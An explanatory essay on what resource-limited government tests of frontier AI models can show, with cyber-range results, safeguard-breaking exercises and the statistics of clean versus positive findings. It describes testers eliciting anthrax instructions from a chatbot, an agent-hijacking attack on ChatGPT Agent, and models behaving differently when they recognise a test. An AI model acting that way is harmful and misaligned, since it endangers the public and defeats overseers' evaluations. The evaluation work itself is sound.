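# What resource-limited government tests can and cannot establish about frontier model risk

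## Government model tests and the claims they might support

Government institutes test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, often before their developers release them. The testers look for abilities that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. They also try to defeat the safeguards (refusal training, filters, monitoring and account controls) that limit users' access to a model's abilities. The United Kingdom set up the first such institute in late 2023, and other governments followed.

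In most of these tests, a small team gets a model for days or weeks, usually on terms the developer has agreed to, and then has to reach some conclusion about it. Whether such a test can do more than catch gross hazards depends on the claim it is supposed to support. The claim "this model is safe to release" needs far more evidence than "this model took over a simulated company network".

### Who tests, and under what authority

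The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is a research organisation inside the British government's science department. UK AISI puts its technical staff at more than 100. It has no direct regulatory powers, so developers hand over their models voluntarily and may release them whatever the institute finds. A House of Lords exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* turned on exactly this. One peer complained that the institute had found ways round the guardrails of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, before their launch, and that Anthropic had released regardless. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both beforehand. (Whether Anthropic had repaired the weaknesses by then is a separate matter, which the complaint did not settle.)

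In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office of the Commerce Department, does this work. By November 2026 it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It too works by agreement. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models from five major labs* reported in May 2026 that CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers also supplied versions with weakened guardrails. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to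 it.

*How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. *Article 92* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission) allows the office to evaluate a model if the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate risks on a European scale. The office may request access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, "including source code", and may appoint outside experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses access risks a fine.

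The EU AI Office is short of staff. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, described the responsible unit as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. For cyber risks, a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini will build evaluation tools and carry out assessments on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*. The office's first formal requests to developers, on 24 August, were for information, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can demand access to a model but has to contract out much of its testing, whereas the institute with a hundred technical staff can only request access.

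### The kinds of test

Question sets are the cheapest kind of test. The tester puts hundreds of questions to a model automatically, and a second language model grades the answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote. A question might describe a laboratory procedure that keeps failing and ask what to change, and the marking scheme would list the points a competent biologist should raise. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year of testing, warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone. Answering exam-style questions differs from how people use models, and the automatic grader makes mistakes.

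Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal. Software known as scaffolding lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. A common exercise is to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. A larger test uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. Zero Energy, the hardest range UK AISI had built by December 2026, took five months to construct, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The institute's paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the range as a company network whose security design had been reviewed and which contained no deliberately planted way in. The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the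 older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Attempts to break safeguards test whether a user can access a capability that the developer has tried to block. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reporter visiting UK AISI watched four experts work on a chatbot until it would share instructions for making anthrax. They asked for a list of ingredients in various ways, and when the chatbot declined, they used a custom algorithm. Success in this kind of test shows that the safeguards failed, but a biologist would have to assess whether the instructions would work, which is a question about capability.

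Human uplift studies measure how much a model's help improves people's work on a task. Ilott and Leung, in *Our First Year*, likened them to randomised controlled trials. The participants are "representative users", such as novices or computer science undergraduates. Half of a class might try a hacking exercise with the model and the other half with only a search engine. The task has to be harmless but still resemble the harmful one closely enough to be informative, which is hard to arrange. These studies come closest to measuring what governments worry about, a person using a model to do damage that he could not have done alone. But they are slow and costly, and UK AISI did not think it practical to run one for every hazard.

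### The vocabulary of a result

A test produces a positive finding when the tester observes a dangerous capability, a harmful behaviour or a safeguard failure. It produces a clean result when the tester looks for one of these problems and does not observe it. A clean result is a false negative if the problem exists. A test's sensitivity is the probability that it finds a problem that exists.

A test that makes little effort to draw out a model's abilities has poor sensitivity, meaning it is likely to miss capabilities the model has. Testers can raise sensitivity through elicitation, which is the work of drawing out the model's best performance with better prompts, tools, additional training (fine-tuning) and larger computing budgets. Even thorough elicitation leaves open whether the system is safe to use. Showing that requires a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system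 is safe enough in a stated use. The test result would be one piece of that evidence, alongside evidence about the rest of the system and who will use it.

A test with low sensitivity will still find gross hazards, because they are large enough to show up in even a cursory check.

### One test, from the model's arrival to the report

*Early lessons*, from 2024, describes how UK AISI intended a pre-release test to proceed. The institute called its scheme of testing tiers an "ideal end state", so actual tests may well have involved less.

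Before the model arrives, staff design the tests, measure how people and earlier models perform on them, and draft the report, including the kinds of headline claims they expect to make. This preparation saves days later, and it determines which hazards the tests can find. If no one had the months to build a test for some route to harm, the report will contain no bad news about it, and readers won't see that a staff shortage left it untested.

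The developer then grants access. UK AISI wanted both the version of the model that the public will get and a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse. It also wanted to switch the other safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model, and talk with the engineers who knew it best. Any access the developer withholds limits what testers can conclude. For example, if testers have only the public version and it refuses a request, they cannot tell whether the model could have answered without its refusal training. Sometimes the final model does not exist yet, so the institute considered doing most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the public would get. How similar it would have to be was an open scientific question.

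Testing runs in tiers, starting with automated tests that take a few days. If the results are concerning or surprising, staff spend another week or two on manual elicitation, new attacks on the safeguards and some expert probing. A large jump in capability would justify several more weeks for full red-teaming (specialists attacking the model in depth) and perhaps an uplift study.

Running quick tests first, and thorough ones only if the quick tests find cause for concern, is a sensible way to ration scarce experts. But UK AISI itself has pointed out that if the quick tests return a false negative, the thorough ones never start. The quick tests are also the cheapest and least sensitive.

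Limited resources also affect testing within each tier. Red-teamers usually run a given scenario only once, so an attack that works one time in five will probably look like one that fails. Computing budgets matter too, because a model that has failed when the money runs out might have succeeded with more. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarised a UK AISI briefing, which warned that low-budget evaluations risk underestimating a model and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

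The final steps are quality checks and the report to the developer, which should arrive before release. If the launch date is fixed and time runs short, the checks, repeat runs and the developer's time to fix problems are the most likely to be cut. The public may see only some of the results. Ilott and Leung wrote that UK AISI could not publish all its results because many contain sensitive material, and CAISI stopped publishing its assessments altogether in June 2026.

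### The ladder of claims

People draw at least five different claims from tests like these. In rising order of what they demand:

1. The model can do at least this.
2. It does more, or less, than a reference model.
3. It cannot do more than this.
4. It will not behave harmfully.
5. Releasing it is acceptably safe.

One genuine success is enough to establish a lower bound on what a model can do, but the tester still has to check what task the model actually completed. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error in Zero Energy gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended, though no login credentials. The runs therefore showed that the two Astra models can take over a well-defended network from a position inside it, but not that they can break in from outside.

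A comparison with a reference model needs a second set of runs under the same conditions, enough runs that luck does not explain the gap, and equal effort on both models. If testers spend a week tuning prompts for the new model and reuse them on the old one, some of the difference they measure comes from the tuning. *Early lessons* raised this as a practical problem because the institute had to decide, under time pressure, how much elicitation to give each model. Small differences in effort seem unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one in Zero Energy, where one model accounts for every completed run, but they could explain a gap between closer scores.

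A claim that a model cannot do more than it did in testing sets an upper bound on its capabilities. One success proves that a model can do something, but to prove that it cannot, testers would have to rule out every prompt, tool, round of fine-tuning and computing budget that anyone might use, including methods nobody has invented yet. Testers can only try a sample of these, and to argue that the sample was good enough, they must separately demonstrate the test's sensitivity. In 2024 UK AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to come close to the ceiling that a well-motivated actor might reach. In December 2026, with far more elaborate tests, it still presented the Zero Energy results as minimum capabilities and, as Engadget reported, told readers that the models could probably do more. The institute had also predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the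 range.

A model could satisfy the fourth claim, about harmful behaviour, without satisfying the third, about ability, because it might be able to attack a network but reliably decline to do so. If a model has the ability, the tester has to show how it will act across all the situations in which people will use it, most of which look nothing like a test. The model may also recognise that it is probably being tested (evaluation awareness) and act differently as a result, so the evidence has to include some reason to think that its behaviour in the test resembles its behaviour elsewhere.

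The claim that release is acceptably safe depends on factors outside the model, including who will have access, whether the safeguards hold in the public version, how well potential victims can defend themselves, and how bad the harm would be. A strong safety case might justify releasing a quite dangerous model to a few vetted users, while a weak one might not justify releasing a much less capable model to everyone. The claim also requires a decision about how much risk is acceptable, which testing alone cannot settle. Martino Lena argues that what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing are also decisions, and that developers now make them without having to disclose them as such. UK AISI has refused to make this fifth claim. Its tests are not "government safety certificates", Ilott and Leung wrote, and the institute never endorses the safety of a particular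 model.

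## What a positive finding establishes

A model's success at a task is equally strong evidence of ability whether the team had three days to test it or three months. If the model takes over a simulated network on the second day, better prompts or a larger computing budget might have revealed further abilities, but they would not change the finding that it can do this. Limited time and access make successes harder to get, so they give no reason to doubt one that occurs.

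The lower bound holds only under the conditions of the test, so the testers have to record which version of the model they used and what tools and help it had. People who overstate a positive finding have usually left out one of these conditions.

The same reasoning applies to safeguards. If a tester gets a chatbot to give instructions it should withhold, and a colleague can repeat the trick, then that version of the chatbot has a weakness, no matter how many other attacks it resisted. The repetition matters because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, and a trick that worked only once might be of little use to an attacker.

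### The Last Ones

UK AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a corporate network. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. To do this, the model must map the network, exploit weaknesses, steal credentials, move between machines and reverse-engineer software. The designers divided the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and estimated that it would take a person about 20 hours. The model works with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, and can use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

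No model had finished the range before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, which is not far above Opus 4.6's average, so much of the gap between the two models came from the three complete attacks.

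Those three attacks support UK AISI's fairly narrow claim that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company systems on its own once someone has given it network access. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms, so the institute would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, a second range that simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the network, so the failure was little evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. Anyone who had taken the April failure as a limit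 on Mythos Preview would have had to revise that view, while the three April successes remained valid.

### What ten runs can show

Three successes in ten attempts show that the model can finish the range, but they give only a rough estimate of how often it would. A 95 percent confidence interval is the usual way to express this uncertainty. For this result, the "exact" version runs from about 7 to 65 percent. Its lower limit is the success rate at which three or more successes in ten attempts would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, and its upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would be equally rare.

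If a model's true success rate is *p*, the chance of twelve successes in twelve attempts is *p*¹². Setting that equal to 0.025 gives *p* ≈ 0.74, so even a perfect record is compatible with a model that fails about one time in four.

| Model | Range | Attempts finished | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
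| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs | 72–100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

The two intervals for The Last Ones overlap a good deal. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a real difference, but Fisher's exact test on the counts gives little evidence of one. If the two checkpoints were equally able, a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear about 37 percent of the time. The newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which its predecessor had not, and this is better evidence that it had improved.

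A low success rate can still matter. At 7 percent, the bottom of the April interval, someone making 30 independent attempts would have a nearly 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Early failures against a real company might alert someone, whereas failures in The Last Ones only used up tokens.

These intervals measure only chance variation in one test under one set of conditions. If the test itself is flawed, every run shares the flaw, and another hundred runs would narrow the interval without correcting the flaw. This caution applies to Zero Energy.

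### Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a much harder target than The Last Ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* describes it as the network of a fictional research company, with three separate Active Directory "forests" for corporate, management and research systems. (Active Directory is Microsoft's software for managing accounts and permissions, and a forest is its outermost security boundary.) Staff use single sign-on, administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and the machines run automated endpoint protection. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the range. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, which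 relied on another outlet's summary for this.

The goal was to recover the password hash of the research domain's main administrator account. A hash is a scrambled form of a password, and this one would have let an attacker act as the administrator. The models started from a Kali Linux machine with no login credentials, and the testers told them only the goal. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

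GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, Engadget reported.

UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November, according to Diario TI. Twelve runs at the median price would cost about $2,000. The institute could establish a striking lower bound in four days for a modest sum only because it had already spent five months building the range. A team that received the model in November without such a range could not have learned the same thing in four days at any price. Even so, the range "was solved the first time we used it," the institute wrote, as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

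The disabled safeguards were not the only thing that made the models' task easier than a real attack would be. The network had no security team, human or AI, to notice an intruder and respond. Help Net Security lists several more. The testers had switched off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, along with the virtualisation-based security it belongs to, because these worked badly in the simulation. The software patches dated from before September 2026. The network was small and entirely on the company's own premises, with no cloud services, real users or legacy systems. (It isn't obvious that this last group helped the models. Legacy systems, for instance, usually help the attacker.)

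The setup error that gave the models their head start is a bigger problem, because it changes what they achieved. The design required them to take over the company's external machines before reaching protected services, but a misconfigured router let them reach those services directly by faking connections that seemed to come from inside the network. Diario TI reports that the institute's own review of the range had missed the error. All twelve successful runs began with this advantage, so they are no better evidence than a single success would be that the models can break in from outside. According to Mathur, UK AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and test two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside.

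Other conditions held the models back. Better scaffolding, larger budgets or a person steering the model might have improved the results, which is why the institute presented them as a minimum. But the minimum applies only to this network and starting position, and the models might do worse on a network with a competent security team. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the result doesn't prove AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organization today" or show that a model could evade a capable security team.

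A private evaluation, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives some idea of how much performance can vary between targets. In attacks on real software and hardware, the model succeeded on 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none in the top tier, Elite. These results don't contradict Zero Energy, because the targets were different and the failures don't establish an upper limit on what the model can do. But they are a reason not to generalize from a perfect record on one hardened network to hardened systems as a whole.

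For some decisions, a lower bound is enough. OpenAI counts a model as "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. A model that can do more than this still meets the threshold. Zero Energy comes close to the second description, because the network was hardened and the models had only a bare objective and worked out their own methods. The router fault leaves some doubt about whether the attacks meet the "from start to finish" condition, and success on a simulated network would need a separate argument to count. Still, after twelve successes, a developer would find it hard to argue that the model was nowhere near the threshold.

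### When the test is wrong

A positive finding can be false if the test counts something as a success that isn't one. The program that marks the answers may accept a wrong one. The solution may have been in the model's training data, or the model may have found a shortcut that avoids the skill being tested. In a safeguard test, the chatbot may produce confident instructions that would not work.

Zero Energy protects fairly well against the crudest of these errors. According to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a model had to supply the correct password hash to pass. It could hardly have guessed the hash or persuaded a grader to accept a plausible substitute. The testers had also cut off the internet, so the models could not look anything up or get help. The remaining problem was the router fault, which makes the result a false positive only if someone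 reads it as a break-in from outside.

Familiar problems can also inflate a score. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but only 39.0 percent on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The new flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about some of the old ones in training, in which case part of the perfect score measured memory. Either way, 39 percent is the safer estimate of how well the model exploits flaws that nobody has yet written about.

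Testers can usually track down errors like these, because a positive finding gives them a particular event to examine. They can read the log of the run, check each step of the attack, fix the fault and rerun the test. A clean result may not contain any such event.

### Comparisons and trends

Short tests would be useful even if they caught only obvious hazards, but they can also show how a new model compares with older ones. This works even if the test understates what the models can do, as long as every model takes the same test and it understates them all by about the same amount.

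The difference between the two models on Zero Energy is hard to attribute to luck. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve of its runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol, the older OpenAI model, failed every time. The press accounts don't give the number of Sol's attempts, but even if it made only three, the probability that all three failures in the fifteen runs would be Sol's by chance is 1 in 455.

Most comparisons are closer than this. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives UK AISI's scores on its expert-level hacking tasks as 71.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4 and 48.6 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview clearly lead, but it would be rash to say which is better. On the cyber range The Last Ones, their order depends on the Mythos checkpoint. GPT-5.5 finished that range in 2 of 10 attempts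 by the institute's first count and 3 of 10 by a later one, which puts it level with the April version of Mythos Preview and behind the newer one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that sceptics had used GPT-5.5's similar scores on various cyber tests to argue that Anthropic was exaggerating.

A comparison also requires testing both models. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Zero Energy results show that the Astra models are "far more capable" than Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. The Astra models may be more capable, but these results can't show it, because *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* covers only three models, all from OpenAI. The institute has said it will test other companies' models on the range.

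With enough comparisons, UK AISI can estimate a trend. It calculates the length of cyber task that each leading model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long an expert would take. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out, so it doesn't depend heavily on one model's result. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both estimated trends by a wide margin.

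UK AISI acknowledges that its measurement is less reliable for the longest tasks. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so the suite can no longer determine the longest task the model could complete. The institute keeps the limit to compare new models with old ones. But newer models gain more from extra tokens, so the same limit probably restricts them more, and the true trend may be steeper than the measured one.

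Governments can act on comparisons like these quickly. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Eight days later the British business secretary, Liz Kendall, told business leaders in an open letter that the institute had found it "substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model we have previously assessed", according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. She could warn companies to patch their systems without knowing the most the model could do.

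Trends also give some warning of when a capability will spread. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the leading models by 6 to 10 months in UK AISI's 2025 tests, and the gap has since narrowed. Haigh put it at 4 to 6 months and concluded that open models as capable as Astra at cyberattacks would probably arrive during 2027. But the institute has cautioned that its measurements don't show whether open models will match the most recent jumps in capability.

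### Weaknesses found and fixed

When testers break a safeguard, the developer can repair it. For example, CAISI used ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, to help find conventional software vulnerabilities in the system itself. CAISI combined these with agent hijacking, an attack in which malicious instructions in the material an agent reads take control of what it does. According to OpenAI, the combined attack bypassed several AI-based protections and worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the problems within one business day of CAISI's report.

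A 50 percent success rate is more than enough to show a serious weakness. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried four times would get through at least once about 94 percent of the time. The finding also led to a fix, which required no judgment about the overall safety of ChatGPT Agent. CAISI only had to be right about one route into the system, and OpenAI could check that by following the same route.

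Government testers have done similar work before release. Anthropic says that CAISI and UK AISI each examined several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers before deployment, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. These classifiers are filters that detect attempts to get round a model's restrictions. Repeated testing is valuable because a repair may fail, or may block one wording of an attack but let through another. VentureBeat reported that red teams found seven "universal" exploits in ChatGPT Agent and that OpenAI put fixes in place before launch. VentureBeat described UK AISI's access to the agent's internal reasoning as the real breakthrough.

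A finding about a safeguard goes out of date when the developer changes the safeguard. Developers can keep it useful by adding the old attack to the tests they run on later versions, as OpenAI says it did for GPT-6 Astra with attacks from earlier rounds of testing. A pass shows that the old attacks still fail, but not how many other attacks would work. Some still do. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions), up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

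Private red teams also find weaknesses, but a government can add knowledge that the developer doesn't have and often isn't allowed to see. The NCSC, which helped to review Zero Energy, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Professional Security's *Comment on NCSC 'unprecedented' review*. People with access to secret reporting on real attackers can choose more realistic targets and recognise a dangerous answer that would look harmless to an outsider. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic described the government teams' expertise in cybersecurity and threat modelling (working out who might attack a system, and how) as instrumental in evaluating possible attacks on its systems. Anthropic was praising their expertise in general, so its statement doesn't show how much depended on classified information.

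Secrecy also makes a positive finding harder to check. If the reason an answer is dangerous is classified, the government can tell the developer to block the answer but may not be able to explain why, and outside scientists can't repeat the assessment. A working exploit is easier to share, and the developer can run it to confirm that its own system fails.

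## How much a clean result can show

Testers who find no harm can report only how many attempts they made. That count supports a claim about risk, but usually a weaker one than readers expect, and one line of arithmetic is enough to calculate how weak.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a model does something harmful in a fraction *p* of trials, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the odds on the next. Each trial comes out clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* trials all come out clean with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual convention is to find the rate at which this would happen only 5 percent of the time:

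(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

At any higher rate, a completely clean run would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring, so this *p* is the 95 percent upper limit on the rate. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, the limit is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is reasonably large. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In 1995, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, to remember the rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero or had not yet had a disaster of their own.

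| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the rate | Harmful events in ten million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 million |
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

Ten is the number of attempts UK AISI reported for each model on its cyber range The Last Ones. A model that failed all ten might still succeed about one time in four. (The intervals given earlier for that range put 2.5 percent on each side. On that convention, ten failures out of ten would give a limit of 31 percent.)

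A harm that occurs once in 100,000 relevant uses would happen about 100 times in ten million, but 300 trials would miss it 99.7 percent of the time. Whether 100 occurrences is a lot depends on the harm. A government institute doesn't need to worry about a model being rude to 100 people, but even one set of working instructions for a pathogen could be unacceptable.

### What counts as a trial

The limit depends on *n*, and testers have some freedom in choosing what to count. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) describes a protocol for evaluating AI systems. In a control condition with nothing to find, the protocol wrongly admitted 0 of 20 components, which gives an upper limit of 13.9 percent. A finer count of the same results gives 0 of 54 and a limit of 5.4 percent. The paper bases its safety claim on the coarser count, which is the more cautious choice.

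A published figure may also measure the wrong thing. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a July preprint from the company research group APIsec Research Labs, cites Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a stock refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many of those were harmful. A claim about deployment needs the rate per response, because users receive responses, and readers can't calculate that rate from the published numbers.

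Prompts also come in families. A test writer might take 12 templates and produce 25 variations on each, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse its siblings. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three hundred prompts are then worth about 88 independent ones, and the upper limit rises from 1 percent to roughly 3.4 percent. (Kaur warns that this shortcut is approximate and recommends a statistical model that handles the dependence directly.)

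### From a clean result to a belief about the hazard

The upper limit describes how surprising a clean run would be at a given rate, but readers of a test report usually want to know how likely the model is to have the hazard given that testing found nothing. That also depends on how likely the hazard was before testing, and Bayes' rule combines the two.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous capability, and that the test never raises a false alarm. Imagine 100 models in this position. Twenty have the capability and 80 do not. A test with 40 percent sensitivity catches 8 of the 20 and passes the other 12, along with all 80 harmless models. So 12 of the 92 models with a clean result are dangerous, or 13 percent. A test with 90 percent sensitivity would miss only 2, leaving 2 dangerous models among 82, or 2.4 percent. In general, if the prior probability is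 π and the sensitivity is *s*, the probability that remains after a clean result is

π(1 − *s*) / [π(1 − *s*) + (1 − π)]

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Lowering the estimated chance of a hazard from one in five to one in eight, as the weak test does, is informative but probably not enough to change a decision about release. With a higher prior, more risk remains after a clean result. If the chance of the hazard was 50 percent to begin with, a clean result leaves it at 37.5 percent with the 40 percent test and 9 percent with the 90 percent test.

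Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue against choosing a neutral prior to avoid disagreement when the event has not yet happened. Different "neutral" priors can give conflicting advice, and a deliberately cautious upper bound can mislead anyone who uses it in a later calculation. They write that "It is better to be candid than conservative". For a frontier model, the candid prior would draw on how its predecessors did and how fast the trend is moving. It could still be badly wrong, as UK AISI's forecast for Zero Energy was.

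Repeating a weak test helps most when the runs are independent. Five independent runs of the 40 percent test would all miss a real capability only 8 percent of the time (0.6⁵), and five clean results would lower the 20 percent prior to about 2 percent. But if the test misses the capability for a reason that all five runs share, such as a poor prompt or a missing tool, the last four runs add no information, and the probability that the model has the capability stays at 13 percent, as it was after the first. This is the main reason not to count each run in a long list of clean results as new evidence.

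### When the harm is too rare for the test

Kaur applies Bayesian reasoning to harms that a model produces only occasionally. The paper compares two hypotheses about the model's harm rate: an elevated rate *p*, and an acceptable rate *rp*, where *r* is usually one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean sheet is the probability of seeing no harm at the elevated rate, divided by the probability of seeing none at the acceptable rate:

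[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means that the clean result is no evidence, and smaller ratios are more reassuring. A clean result on the same prompts can be strong evidence about a common harm but almost no evidence about a rare one. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean result on all 520 has a ratio of 0.77, which would lower a 20 percent belief in the higher rate to 16 percent. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07, and the same belief falls below 2 percent.

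Kaur turns the formula round to find how many clean, independent prompts it would take to reach a given standard:

| Elevated harm rate | Prompts to halve the odds | Prompts to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

Kaur then assumes that nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials. On that assumption, if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, no feasible set of prompts can even halve the odds. Halving the odds is a low standard, since it would only lower a 20 percent belief to 11 percent. If a regulator required a tenfold cut, the boundary would rise to about 4.6 in 100,000. Nobody has good measurements of the rates for biological or nuclear hazards, so Kaur doesn't claim that they fall below the boundary, only that if they do, testers should stop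 asking for larger question sets and look for other evidence.

Kaur chose the ceiling of 100,000, and how reasonable it is depends on the test. A tester with an automatic grader might well exceed it on short questions, but it is very high for a cyber range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that price, 100,000 runs would cost $16.8 million, more than CAISI's annual budget.

A single harmful answer settles whether a model can produce one, provided the testers can reproduce it. One of Kaur's results concerns how often a model does harm, and there a single harmful answer can be weaker evidence than a clean result. When the elevated rate is 1 in 100, finding no harmful answers in 520 prompts is stronger evidence than finding one. Finding one counts in the model's favour, because the elevated rate would have produced about five and the acceptable rate two or three. When the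 elevated rate is below about 1.3 in 1,000, one harmful answer is the stronger evidence. Kaur agrees that a clean result is almost no evidence about whether the model can produce a harmful answer at all. Tests for dangerous capabilities are mostly meant to find out whether a model can do something, so clean results are much weaker evidence there than positive findings.

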